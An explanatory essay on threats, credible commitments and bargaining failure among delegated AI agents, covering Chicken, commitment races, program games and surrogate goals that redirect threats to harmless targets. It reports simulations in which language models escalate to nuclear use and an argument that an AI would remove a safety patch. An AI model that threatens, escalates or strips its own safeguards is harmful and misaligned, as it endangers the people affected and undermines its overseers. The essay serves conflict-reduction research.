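# Threats, commitments and surrogate goals: can delegated agents bargain with less harm?

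## Threats, commitments and delegated bargaining

Two or more parties bargain when they would all gain from some agreement but disagree about which one. Examples include wage talks, border disputes, lawsuits that might still settle and haggling over a house. Most bargaining ends in a deal. Some ends in a bargaining failure, an outcome such as a strike, a trial or a war that every party likes less than some agreement they could have reached.

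Threats contribute heavily to such failures. A threat works best when the party making it cannot back down, but that party may then end up carrying it out. People have long bargained through lawyers, diplomats and union negotiators, and are now starting to bargain through AI agents, which may be able to bind themselves in ways that people cannot. One proposal for limiting the harm is to give such an agent a surrogate goal, something harmless that it protects as firmly as its owner's real interests, in the hope that others will threaten that instead. The proposal rests on a few ideas from game theory, most from the 1950s.

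### A game of Chicken

A game in normal form consists of a list of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player likes that outcome, all things considered. The players choose their actions at the same time.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, use the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, with a desert between them in which geologists have just found oil. Each country can send its army to demand the desert, or it can refrain and keep the army at home for defence. If both demand, they fight a ruinous war. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell:

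| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Games with this structure are called Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers drive toward each other and the one who swerves loses face.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. Suppose Aliceland demands and Bobbesia refrains. Bobbesia gets 0 and would get −3 by demanding, while Aliceland gets 2 and would get 1 by refraining, so this is an equilibrium. So is the reverse, where Bobbesia demands and Aliceland refrains. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either country could go from 1 to 2 by sending its army. The trouble with Chicken is that each country prefers a different equilibrium, and if each plays for the one it prefers, they go to war.

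Both of these equilibria are pure, meaning that each player picks one action for certain. In a mixed equilibrium, the players randomise. If Bobbesia demands with probability *p*, Aliceland earns an average of −3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 5*p* by demanding and 1 − *p* by refraining. These are equal when *p* = 1/4. If both countries demand with probability 1/4, neither can do better by changing its odds, so this is also an equilibrium. War then breaks out with probability 1/16, and each side earns 3/4 on average. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, pure or mixed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem for games between computer programs.

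A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves no party worse off and at least one better off. Every other cell of the table is a Pareto improvement on the war. Moving from the mixed equilibrium to certain mutual restraint is also a Pareto improvement, since both average payoffs rise from 3/4 to 1. Moving from "Aliceland takes the desert" to mutual restraint is not, because Aliceland's payoff drops from 2 to 1. Both countries can therefore agree that war is bad and still disagree about who should get the desert.

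In Oesterheld and Conitzer's full version of the game, a country has a third action, which is to disband its army. A country that disarms and makes no demand gets −5 against an armed neighbour and at most 1 against an unarmed one. Keeping the army at home gets it at least 0 in the first case and 5 in the second. Disarming is therefore worse whatever the neighbour does, which makes it a strictly dominated action. Game theorists usually assume that a competent player never takes such an action. Neither demanding nor refraining dominates the other, because which is better depends on what the other side does.

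### What makes an announcement a threat

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) asked what happens when players can do something before they choose, such as announcing a plan or destroying an option. In *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, Fontaine (2024) traces this work to negotiations over American foreign aid; the application to nuclear strategy came later.

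Schelling defines a threat as an announcement that one will respond to the other party's conduct with an act one would plainly prefer not to carry out when the time comes. A landowner who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, since she would want to call them anyway. If she says she will shoot him, she is making a threat. A warning gives the other party true information, which may leave both sides better off. A threat needs something more to be believed, because the recipient can work out that the threatener will have no reason to carry it out, since "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end," as Schelling puts it.

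A credible commitment fills the gap by binding a party's future conduct in a way that others can see and have reason to believe. Schelling's simplest case involves no threat. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so he would walk away, and he need only show the seller the contract. Schelling also noticed that the seller can find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. A commitment's strength therefore also depends on the arrangements that stop people from undoing it.

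In Chicken, an unconditional commitment is enough to make the other side yield. If Aliceland's army is visibly marching and cannot turn back, Bobbesia gets 0 if it yields and −3 if it doesn't. A threat instead commits the threatener to one response if the other party refuses and another if it complies, so it is useful only if the other party moves first or can be made to.

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, modelled coercion as a small table in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the answer or punish. His example was a New York bank teller who handed over $3,420 after reading an elderly woman's note saying that she had a glass of acid and would throw it in his face. The mathematician Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, supposes that the teller loses 0 if he resists successfully,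 20 if he complies and 100 if he is punished. If he thinks she will carry out the threat with probability *p*, his expected loss from resisting is 100*p*, so he should comply when *p* is above 1/5. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. The threat can therefore work even if the teller thinks she probably won't carry it out, since a one-in-four chance is enough with these losses.

Ellsberg listed four ways to raise the victim's estimate above the threshold. The threatener can bind herself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that she loses if she backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational for her, or appear (or be) irrational.

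*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial example. Bob runs a business and delegates some of his decisions to an AI agent. Alice, a rival, announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless his agent withdraws from the local market. She gains nothing from the advertisements themselves. If Bob's agent refuses and she runs them, she loses $100 and Bob loses customers. Alice is the threatener and Bob's agent is the target. Her announcement is a default threat, which is a threat to do something that harms what Bob really cares about. To make it credible, she might pay an advertising agency in advance and make the money refundable only if Bob leaves the market.

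Threats also need to be distinguished from offers of trade, which is harder than it looks. Instead of threatening Bob, Alice could have offered him $100 to leave. According to the lecture notes *Credible commitments*, a threat requires its maker to give something up when it fails, and a promise when it succeeds. A threat that always worked would therefore require no sacrifice. But once Alice has made her threat, both sides would rather strike some bargain than see the advertisements run, so their payoffs look like those in any other negotiation over a mutual gain. *Factors of extortion scenarios* therefore treats the two payoff structures as equivalent.

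The usual way to tell threats from offers is to compare the outcomes with a default in which nobody announced anything. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives two conditions for a threat: giving in must leave the victim worse off than the default, and carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off than either the default or dropping the matter. Alice's announcement meets both conditions. A strike is harder to classify because the answer depends on which default is used. Schelling counts a costly strike over a few cents an hour as a threat, and it is one if the default is an ordinary working week. If the default is that the workers have no contract with the firm, they are only declining to sell their labour at the price offered. The payoffs do not determine which default is right, so a policy of treating threats differently from offers needs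 some other way to choose one.

### Delegates

Bob is a principal, the party whose interests are at stake, and his AI agent is his delegate. Most people delegate because the delegate is better at the job or has more time. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's story, the two parliaments appoint expert commissions to handle the desert and tell them, roughly, to do what they think best. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) expects people to delegate in the same way to AI agents that hold their bank details, negotiate supply contracts or decide on refunds.

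Delegating also commits the principal, even if no one intended it. Schelling described two ways this can happen. First, the principal can give the agent instructions that the other side can see and that are hard to change. An agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months is in the same position as the buyer with the bet. Second, the principal can bring in someone whose incentives differ from his own. An insurance company's threat to sue over a dented car is more credible than the motorist's, because the company has thousands of other claims to think about and would damage its reputation by backing down. The principal can even hand a threat to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out and who loses nothing by doing so.

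Both routes are open to AI agents, but how easily an agent can prove its commitment depends on how it is built. Short, explicit code is an unusually good instruction to show an opponent, who can read it and check what it does. But a language model's behaviour arises from neural activations, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe as an opaque black box, so the model may be committed to a course of action and have no way to prove it.

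### Commitments that depend on other commitments

A commitment is conditional when its content depends on what the other parties have committed to. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) mentions climate bills that would bind a country only if other countries' bills had certain terms, and smart contracts (programs on a blockchain) that execute a transaction depending on someone else's contract.

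The program game is the idealised version of delegation. Each player submits a computer program, each program receives the other's code as input, and the programs then choose the actions. The best-known program, only one line long, cooperates if the other program's code equals its own and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it through four authors, beginning with McAfee in 1984. They had in mind the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting strictly dominates cooperating although both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

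The program also works in Chicken, with "refrain" in place of "cooperate" and "demand" in place of "defect". If both countries submit it, the codes match, so both refrain and each gets 1. A country that submits anything else faces a neighbour who demands, and can then do no better than refrain and get 0. Neither gains by switching, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium of the program game, although it was not an equilibrium of the original game.

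The one-line program is brittle because adding a comment to one copy makes the codes differ, and then both defect (*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, 2016). Later programs search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, so the wording of the code matters less. Reading an opponent's program is also no longer purely theoretical. In 2025, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models the source code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when class names that could reveal the strategy were masked.

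Two countries can still both submit the program "always demand" and go to war as a result. This is the underlying reason commitments cause trouble among rational agents.

### Four things that "less conflict" can mean

Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving a market costs Bob $200 and a hostile advertising campaign costs him $1,000. His critical risk is then 1/5, the same as the bank teller's. Over a year his agent receives ten threats like Alice's, gives in to seven and refuses three. The threateners carry out two of the three it refused. Bob loses $2,000 to the two campaigns and $1,400 to the seven concessions.

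Four separate quantities lie behind that total. The first is the harm done by each executed threat, here $1,000. The second is how often threats are executed, here two in ten. The third is how often rivals make threats. The fourth is who gets what, meaning whether Bob keeps his markets or his rivals take them. That can depend simply on whose agent haggles better, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites experiments that found "large disparities" between AI agents in the deals they obtained.

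A measure that improves one of these can worsen another. If a measure made every executed threat harmless to Bob, his loss would fall from $3,400 to $1,400. But if it also drew twice as many threats, and his agent gave in as often as before, his concessions would cost him $2,800. He would then save only $600 instead of $2,000, and his rivals would hold twice as many of his markets.

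## How credible commitments lead rational agents into conflict

A war over the desert is costly whoever wins, so both countries would do better to agree beforehand on a division close to its likely result. Yet wars still happen, which Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called the central puzzle about war. Some leaders are irrational, and some enjoy the spoils while other people do the fighting. Fearon set both cases aside and asked what could stop rational leaders who bear the costs themselves from reaching an agreement.

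### The bargaining range

Suppose the desert is worth 1 in total, and Aliceland and Bobbesia can divide it in any proportion. If they fight, Aliceland wins all of it with probability *p*, and whoever wins, the war leaves Aliceland worse off by *a* and Bobbesia by *b*. Aliceland then expects *p* − *a* from a war and Bobbesia expects 1 − *p* − *b*. Both prefer a peaceful division to war if Aliceland's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, an interval Fearon calls the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total harm from the war, so a division that both prefer exists whenever war does any harm.

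Suppose Aliceland has a 60% chance of winning a war that would cost each side 0.1 of the desert's value. Aliceland expects 0.5 from fighting and Bobbesia expects 0.3, so both prefer any division that gives Aliceland between 0.5 and 0.7 of the desert to war. If a stronger army raised Aliceland's chance of winning to 80%, the range would shift to between 0.7 and 0.9. Both sides would still prefer a division in that range to war, and Aliceland could expect a bigger share without fighting.

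The argument assumes that the parties can divide the prize, but some prizes, such as the Spanish throne, cannot be divided between two princes. Fearon thinks indivisible prizes explain few wars, because the parties can usually add a payment, link the dispute to another one or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts.

### Private information

The parties may fail to find a deal in the range if they disagree about who would win. In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each $20. If both feel certain of victory, both value war at $80, and no division gives each of them $80. Similarly, in 1904 Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved.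 Japan's leaders could not simply announce this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them.

Two sides can also agree on their chances of winning and still go to war, because one doesn't know how much the other minds fighting. Suppose Aliceland makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. It still has a 60% chance of winning and a war cost of 0.1. Bobbesia's cost is now equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, and only Bobbesia knows which. Bobbesia will give up at most 0.7 of the desert if its cost is 0.1, and all of it if its cost is 0.4.

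| Aliceland demands | Bobbesia's cost is 0.1 | Bobbesia's cost is 0.4 | Aliceland's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Bobbesia accepts: 0.7 | Bobbesia accepts: 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | War: 0.5 | Bobbesia accepts: 1 | 0.75 |

Aliceland does better on average by demanding everything, even though this leads to war half the time. Compared with the safe demand, Aliceland gains 0.05 on average and Bobbesia loses 0.15. The difference of 0.1 is the average waste from war. With these figures, Aliceland should demand everything whenever it thinks the high cost is more than 40% likely.

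Aliceland could ask Bobbesia how much a war would harm it, but Bobbesia would say "very little" whether or not that was true, so Aliceland would learn nothing from the answer. Fearon shows that, unless Aliceland picks its demands at random, an announcement that Bobbesia can make without risk or expense does not change the risk of war. For example, on 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German secretary of state had written three days earlier that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be informative, a signal has to involve enough risk or expense that a less determined state might not send it. Mobilising troops is such a signal, but it can also make war more likely.

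### Incompatible commitments

Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which states cannot bind themselves to keep a promise, as is often the case. A rising power would like to promise its declining neighbour that it won't exploit its future strength. The neighbour has no reason to believe the promise, so it attacks while it still can. Agents that can make credible commitments could escape this problem, but they may instead bind themselves to demands that add up to more than there is to divide.

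In 1982, the economist Vincent Crawford modelled how commitments can lead rational parties into conflict, building on Schelling's account of bargaining as a struggle to commit first. Dutta (2011) summarises the result in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*. Both parties simultaneously name the share they want. If the shares add up to more than the whole, each party privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. If neither backs down, there is no deal. Crawford showed that rational parties can fail to reach a deal in this way, and that when a large loss from backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure.

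When backing down is easy, excessive demands become tempting, even though one might expect bargaining to be safer. A party that demands too much can probably withdraw with little loss, and if it can't, the other side probably can. Occasionally neither side can withdraw easily, so the demand leads to conflict.

In some models a commitment can also wear off. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let commitments lapse at random times, after which a negotiator can make a new one. Both negotiators start by committing to incompatible offers, which delays a deal until one commitment lapses. The deal is more equal when commitments decay faster.

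The same two economists had reached a harsher result in 2008, in a model where trying to bind oneself has a small cost and may fail. They repeatedly eliminated strictly dominated strategies. If attempts never fail, three outcomes remain: one party takes the whole surplus, the other party does, or there is a high probability of conflict. If each attempt succeeds with a probability *q* below 1, only one outcome remains, and conflict occurs with probability *q*², which is 81% when attempts succeed 90% of the time.

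The squared term arises because both parties try to bind themselves, and they collide whenever both succeed. A party facing a firm demand for everything gets no more by yielding than by fighting, so it loses almost nothing by trying to bind itself too. If its attempt succeeds and the other side's fails, it takes everything. In the Chicken table, yielding was clearly better than war, but when the parties can divide the prize finely, a demand can leave the other side with only what it would get from fighting.

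Adding more parties doesn't always make bargaining more wasteful. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, a model of group bargaining, there is always a wasteful equilibrium if a deal needs everyone's consent, but every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough. Presumably this is because a majority can leave out a member who has committed to demanding too large a share. Two parties can't do this because neither can make a deal without the other.

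### Commitment races

A party that commits first can usually avoid conflict and take the larger share, like a driver in Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that this gives agents a reason to commit as soon as possible, even before they have thought carefully about what to commit to.

The argument is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Kokotajlo describes them as both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will give in to a credible threat unless they fear for their reputation. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

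Committing first here means binding oneself before learning what the other agent has done, which has little to do with who acts earlier in time. An agent that studies its opponent may discover a commitment to which its best reply is to yield, so it can have a reason to stop thinking about the opponent and commit now. If both agents do this, they may make incompatible commitments that neither can back out of to avoid conflict.

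People have some protection from this because they are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, but she could not have kept it up. An AI agent might only need to alter its code to bind itself. Kokotajlo also suggests that some AI agents may be harder to retaliate against than people, and that reputation may restrain them less.

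DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for research on making conflicts between AI systems less harmful, gives a simple case. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both lock in the demand during that delay, then discover that they have claimed 120% between them.

An obvious safeguard is an escape clause. Each AI could bind its successor to demand 60% unless the other side has made an incompatible commitment, in which case the successor accepts what is left. DiGiovanni points out that an AI may leave this clause out because others could exploit it. If Alice's AI will back down when demands clash, Bob's AI can force a clash by demanding 60%, or 90%, unconditionally.

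Choosing whether to include the clause is another game of Chicken. If neither AI includes it, they fight. If only one does, it gets 40% and the other gets 60%. If both do, suppose they settle on 50% each. If conflict is worth nothing to either of them, there is a mixed equilibrium in which each leaves the clause out 20% of the time, and they fight 4% of the time. The clause helps, but each side still does best when only the other adopts it.

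### Programs that read each other and still clash

Delay is not essential to the problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a program game called the Scheduling Game, in which each side can again read the other's code. Alice and Bob ask their AI assistants to arrange a meeting. There are three possible slots, and they meet only if both assistants choose the same one. Alice's payoff comes first:

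| | Bob's assistant: slot 1 | Bob's assistant: slot 2 | Bob's assistant: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice's assistant: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice's assistant: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice's assistant: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alice wants to meet in slot 1 and Bob wants to meet in slot 2. Bob might submit a program that always picks slot 2, or a more accommodating one that picks slot 2 unless Alice's code is exactly "always slot 1", in which case it picks slot 1. The accommodating program looks like a good choice for Bob because it gets him his preferred slot if Alice's program is flexible, and still gets him a meeting if hers always picks slot 1.

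Suppose Alice thinks Bob will submit the accommodating program with probability *b*, and the stubborn one otherwise. If she submits "always slot 1", she gets 3 against the accommodating program and 0 against the stubborn one, so she expects 3*b* on average. Any other program gets her at most 1, because both of Bob's programs would then pick slot 2. So "always slot 1" is her best choice whenever *b* is above 1/3. If she thinks the two programs are equally likely, she expects 1.5 from it.

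Bob can reason about Alice in the same way. If he does, both submit stubborn programs that ignore each other's code, which they could have read, and Alice and Bob do not meet.

Both of them knew all the payoffs, and both chose the best program given what they believed. They were wrong only about which program the other would submit. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium, in which everyone does as well as they can given their beliefs, but the beliefs may be false. In a Nash equilibrium the beliefs also have to be correct, which is a demanding condition for two parties who choose independently and have never dealt with each other. Slot 3 would at least have given each of them 1. The paper's remedy is a program that can renegotiate to such an outcome after a clash.

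### Disagreement about what is fair

With a shared idea of fairness, both parties could know what to expect. If a game treats the two players alike, they can toss a coin. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, looked at games that don't treat them alike. In one, two players must go to the same concert to get anything. Bach gives them 4 and 1, and Stravinsky gives them 2 each. Three respectable standards of fairness lead to different choices in this game. Maximizing the total payoff favors Bach, by 5 to 4. Maximizing the payoff of whoever does worst favors Stravinsky, by 2 to 1. A third standard, which comes from Nash, maximizes the product of the two payoffs. It favors a coin toss between the concerts, because each concert scores 4, while the toss gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which multiply to 4.5.

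Stastny and colleagues then trained learning agents separately and paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents generally cooperated. In games like the concert one, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same standard, and much worse if they followed different ones. In a game about collecting coins, some agents punished partners for following a different standard of fairness, as if they were cheating.

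Agents that could switch between standards did better and failed to coordinate only when they had no standard in common with their partner. But when a flexible agent was paired with an inflexible one, it followed the inflexible agent's standard. As in the escape-clause problem, this gives a principal a reason to train an inflexible agent.

Such disputes can persist even when both sides fully disclose their payoffs. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) mentions a clash between Nash's standard and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose two heirs are dividing $100 and the younger has no use for more than $50. Nash's standard gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the elder about $67 and the younger about $33, because the most they could get is $100 and $50 respectively. If each insists on the rule that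 favours them, their claims add up to about $117.

Kokotajlo uses the same two standards to show how defensive commitments could start a war. Two artificial general intelligences (AI systems with at least broadly human-level abilities) each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than Nash's solution would give, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give. When they meet years later, each treats the other as a bully and cannot back down from its commitment.

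### Would capable agents foresee this?

Some critics think only foolish agents would get caught in a commitment race. They argue that an agent that yields to whoever commits first gives others a reason to do so, and that a sensible agent would instead adopt a policy that makes committing first unprofitable. Suppose two people are dividing $10 and one insists on $6. The other thinks $5 is fair, and accepts the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first person would then get slightly less than $5 on average, however early or firmly they committed, so anyone who expects this policy does better by asking for $5.

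Kokotajlo replies that agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit early, when it knows less. An agent might therefore commit before it has worked out the better policy. The policy also cannot deter someone who has already irrevocably committed to demanding $6.

It also doesn't rule out conflict between agents with different ideas of fairness. If each side sincerely believes that it deserves $6, each thinks the other deserves $4 and would accept a demand for $6 slightly less than two times in three. If the other side insists on $6 as a matter of principle, more than a third of these negotiations fail.

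Both sides of this debate can accept that good bargaining policies may exist, but they differ over how likely agents are to find them in time. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem. DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably find ways to make conflict less harmful, but worries that they, or the people overseeing them, will first make hasty commitments that rule those ways out.

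### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Experiments with current AI agents can show whether they tend to settle or escalate, although an agent may behave differently in a game than it does elsewhere. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair met in six games and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns.

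On every turn, each leader assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Both then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a leader's action with a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games. The table gives the percentage of its games in which each model reached a given level:

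| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale, and Gemini chose it deliberately once. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Eight options ranged from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

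The games also showed how hard it is to read an opponent's resolve. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. In one game it mostly held back for 18 turns. Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of unfulfilled signals and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign that same turn. Claude usually did what it signalled when the stakes were low, but often went further than its signals once the conflict became nuclear, so an opponent that relied on its earlier record would have underestimated it.

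These results are better evidence about threats than about binding commitments, because a leader could always depart from its signal. The percentages also come from few games, with each model appearing only 14 times, counting both sides of its match against itself. The games with deadlines had different scenarios from those without, so the deadline may not explain all of GPT-5.2's change in behaviour. Every game also produced a winner, which may have made compromise look like losing.

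Payne did not run the same games with people. The closest comparison Payne cites is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

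## The case for redirecting threats to a surrogate goal

If capable agents may still end up in conflict, it makes sense to ask whether the conflict could do less damage. A bargainer can try to stop others from making threats or carrying them out. Someone who adopts a surrogate goal instead tries to change what the threatener does when a threat fails.

Alice threatened to spend $100 on hostile advertisements unless Bob's agent withdrew from the market. Suppose Bob builds his agent to be as averse to Alice burning $100 of her own money as it is to her spending $100 on those advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the threat is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries it out, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed. Preventing the burning is the agent's surrogate goal, and Alice's threat to burn the money is a surrogate threat.

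### Origins

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016, in unpublished work at a research group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Baumann named the idea a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, a December 2017 blog post that was also the first published account.

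In Baumann's example, a woman wants to make money but cares more about staying alive, so an extortionist can demand money by threatening to kill her. She decides to care intensely about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. If she cares enough, the extortionist can extract just as much money from her by threatening to make the sphere. She starts with a utility function *U*, a rule that gives every outcome a payoff, and replaces it with *U* + *V*, where *V* is strongly negative if the sphere exists and zero otherwise.

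People can't easily give themselves a surrogate goal. The closest human example Baumann could think of was the strong reaction some people have to the burning of a flag or a holy book, which may stand in for the success of a country or a religion. He admitted that the example was debatable and that people presumably don't adopt such goals consciously. The designers of an AI system could deliberately give it a surrogate goal from the start.

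The post won $2,000 in a prize competition for work on AI alignment. The judges, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), called adding failsafes to an AI's utility function "a promising idea". Clifton (2020) took up surrogate goals in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on avoiding conflict between powerful AI systems.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, independently arrived at a similar idea while worrying about accidents as well as extortion. An AI that contains an exact description of human values also contains, in effect, a description of the worst possible violation of them. If a cosmic ray flipped a single bit, the AI might start minimising those values instead of maximising them. An extortionist could also use the description to find the most effective threat. Yudkowsky considered one patch but concluded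 that it would fail, because the AI would have a reason to remove it. The patch adds a term *W*, under which the worst possible outcome is that a certain meaningless string of characters appears on a piece of paper. The malfunctioning AI would then fill the universe with such pieces of paper, which would still kill everyone but would avoid the fates worse than death that concerned Yudkowsky here.

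### How the threat moves

Alice can threaten to run the advertisements or to burn the money, and doing either would cost her $100 if the agent refused. If she believes that the agent will give in equally often to both threats, she loses nothing by threatening to burn the money. Bob therefore has to convince her that the surrogate goal is real.

The agent then treats her announcement as it would have treated a threat to run the advertisements. Sometimes it gives in, and Bob loses his place in the market as he would have before. Sometimes it refuses and Alice does not follow through. The outcome differs only when the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat.

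The arrangement depends on Bob delegating this decision to an agent that responds to burnt money in a way he never would. Bob has no reason to care whether Alice burns her own money, so if he could overrule the agent, he would tell it to refuse every time. Alice would foresee this and go back to the advertisements.

With exactly equal weights, Alice has no reason to prefer burning the money to running the advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could make his agent less willing to give in to threats of advertising. But they point out that a threatener who hasn't understood the surrogate goal would then make an ordinary threat and find the agent unusually unwilling to give in.

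Another way is to make the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for Alice. DiGiovanni calls a policy concession-equivalent, at a ratio *α*, if the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would cost the threatener *α* times as much to carry out. If *α* is 1.05, Alice gets as much from threatening to burn $100 as from threatening to spend $105 on advertisements, and she saves $5 whenever she carries out the threat. A higher ratio could also compensate her for the risk that the agent does not respond to the unfamiliar threat as promised.

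The definition refers only to how the target responds, so Bob's agent could have a concession-equivalent policy without disliking burnt money, as long as it reliably acted as if it did. A surrogate goal is one way to produce that behaviour.

### An illustrative account of costs

The figures here are invented. Bob's place in the market is worth $60 to him, and the advertisements would cost him $200 in lost business. His agent gives in to 70% of threats, and Alice carries out half of the threats it refuses.

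Concessions then cost Bob an average of 0.7 × $60 = $42 per threat. The agent refuses 30% of the time and Alice follows through on half of those refusals, so she carries out 15% of her threats. This costs Bob another 0.15 × $200 = $30, bringing his expected loss to $72 per threat. If Alice burns money instead, he loses only the $42 from concessions.

| Average per threat | Alice threatens advertisements | Alice threatens to burn money |
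|---|---|---|
| Bob's loss from concessions | $42 | $42 |
| Bob's loss from executed threats | $30 | $0 |
| **Bob's total loss** | **$72** | **$42** |
| Alice's spending on executed threats | $15 | $15 |

Alice still wins the market 70% of the time and wastes $100 on 15% of her threats. If the market is worth $60 to her as well, her average profit is still $42 − $15 = $27, so she has as much reason to threaten Bob as before. Of the four quantities that "less conflict" can refer to, only the harm done by each executed threat has changed.

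Baumann acknowledged that a surrogate goal does nothing to stop extortionists from gaining resources and perhaps becoming more powerful. He thought more work was needed on that problem, and that a target could combine a surrogate goal with any other defence against extortion. He also wanted the measure to be threatener-neutral, meaning it should make threats neither more nor less attractive.

The saving equals the chance that Alice executes the threat, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of threats that move to the surrogate. A target that always gives in saves nothing, because nobody carries out a threat against it. If only half the threats moved, Bob would save $15 instead of $30. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) later modelled a case where that share is hard to predict, because only the threatener knows what it would lose by carrying out each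 threat.

The saving grows with the threatened harm. If the threat were to do $20,000 of damage and the agent refused just as often, the surrogate goal would cut Bob's expected loss from $3,042 to $42. Baumann had this kind of case in mind when he wrote about s-risks, the risks of suffering on a vast scale. He expected that a threatening AI might pick whatever violated human preferences most effectively, such as killing people. If such a threat is carried out, the harm could far outweigh everything the target has lost through concessions.

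The agent in this illustration sometimes refuses threats of advertisements, even though Bob would lose less on any single threat if it gave in. Refusing costs him $100 on average, since Alice follows through half the time, while giving in costs him $60. Bob may still want the agent to refuse sometimes, because an agent with a reputation for always giving in would probably attract more threats. With the surrogate goal, though, Alice threatens only her own money, so refusals cost Bob nothing. That could tempt him to choose an agent that refuses more often in the first place.

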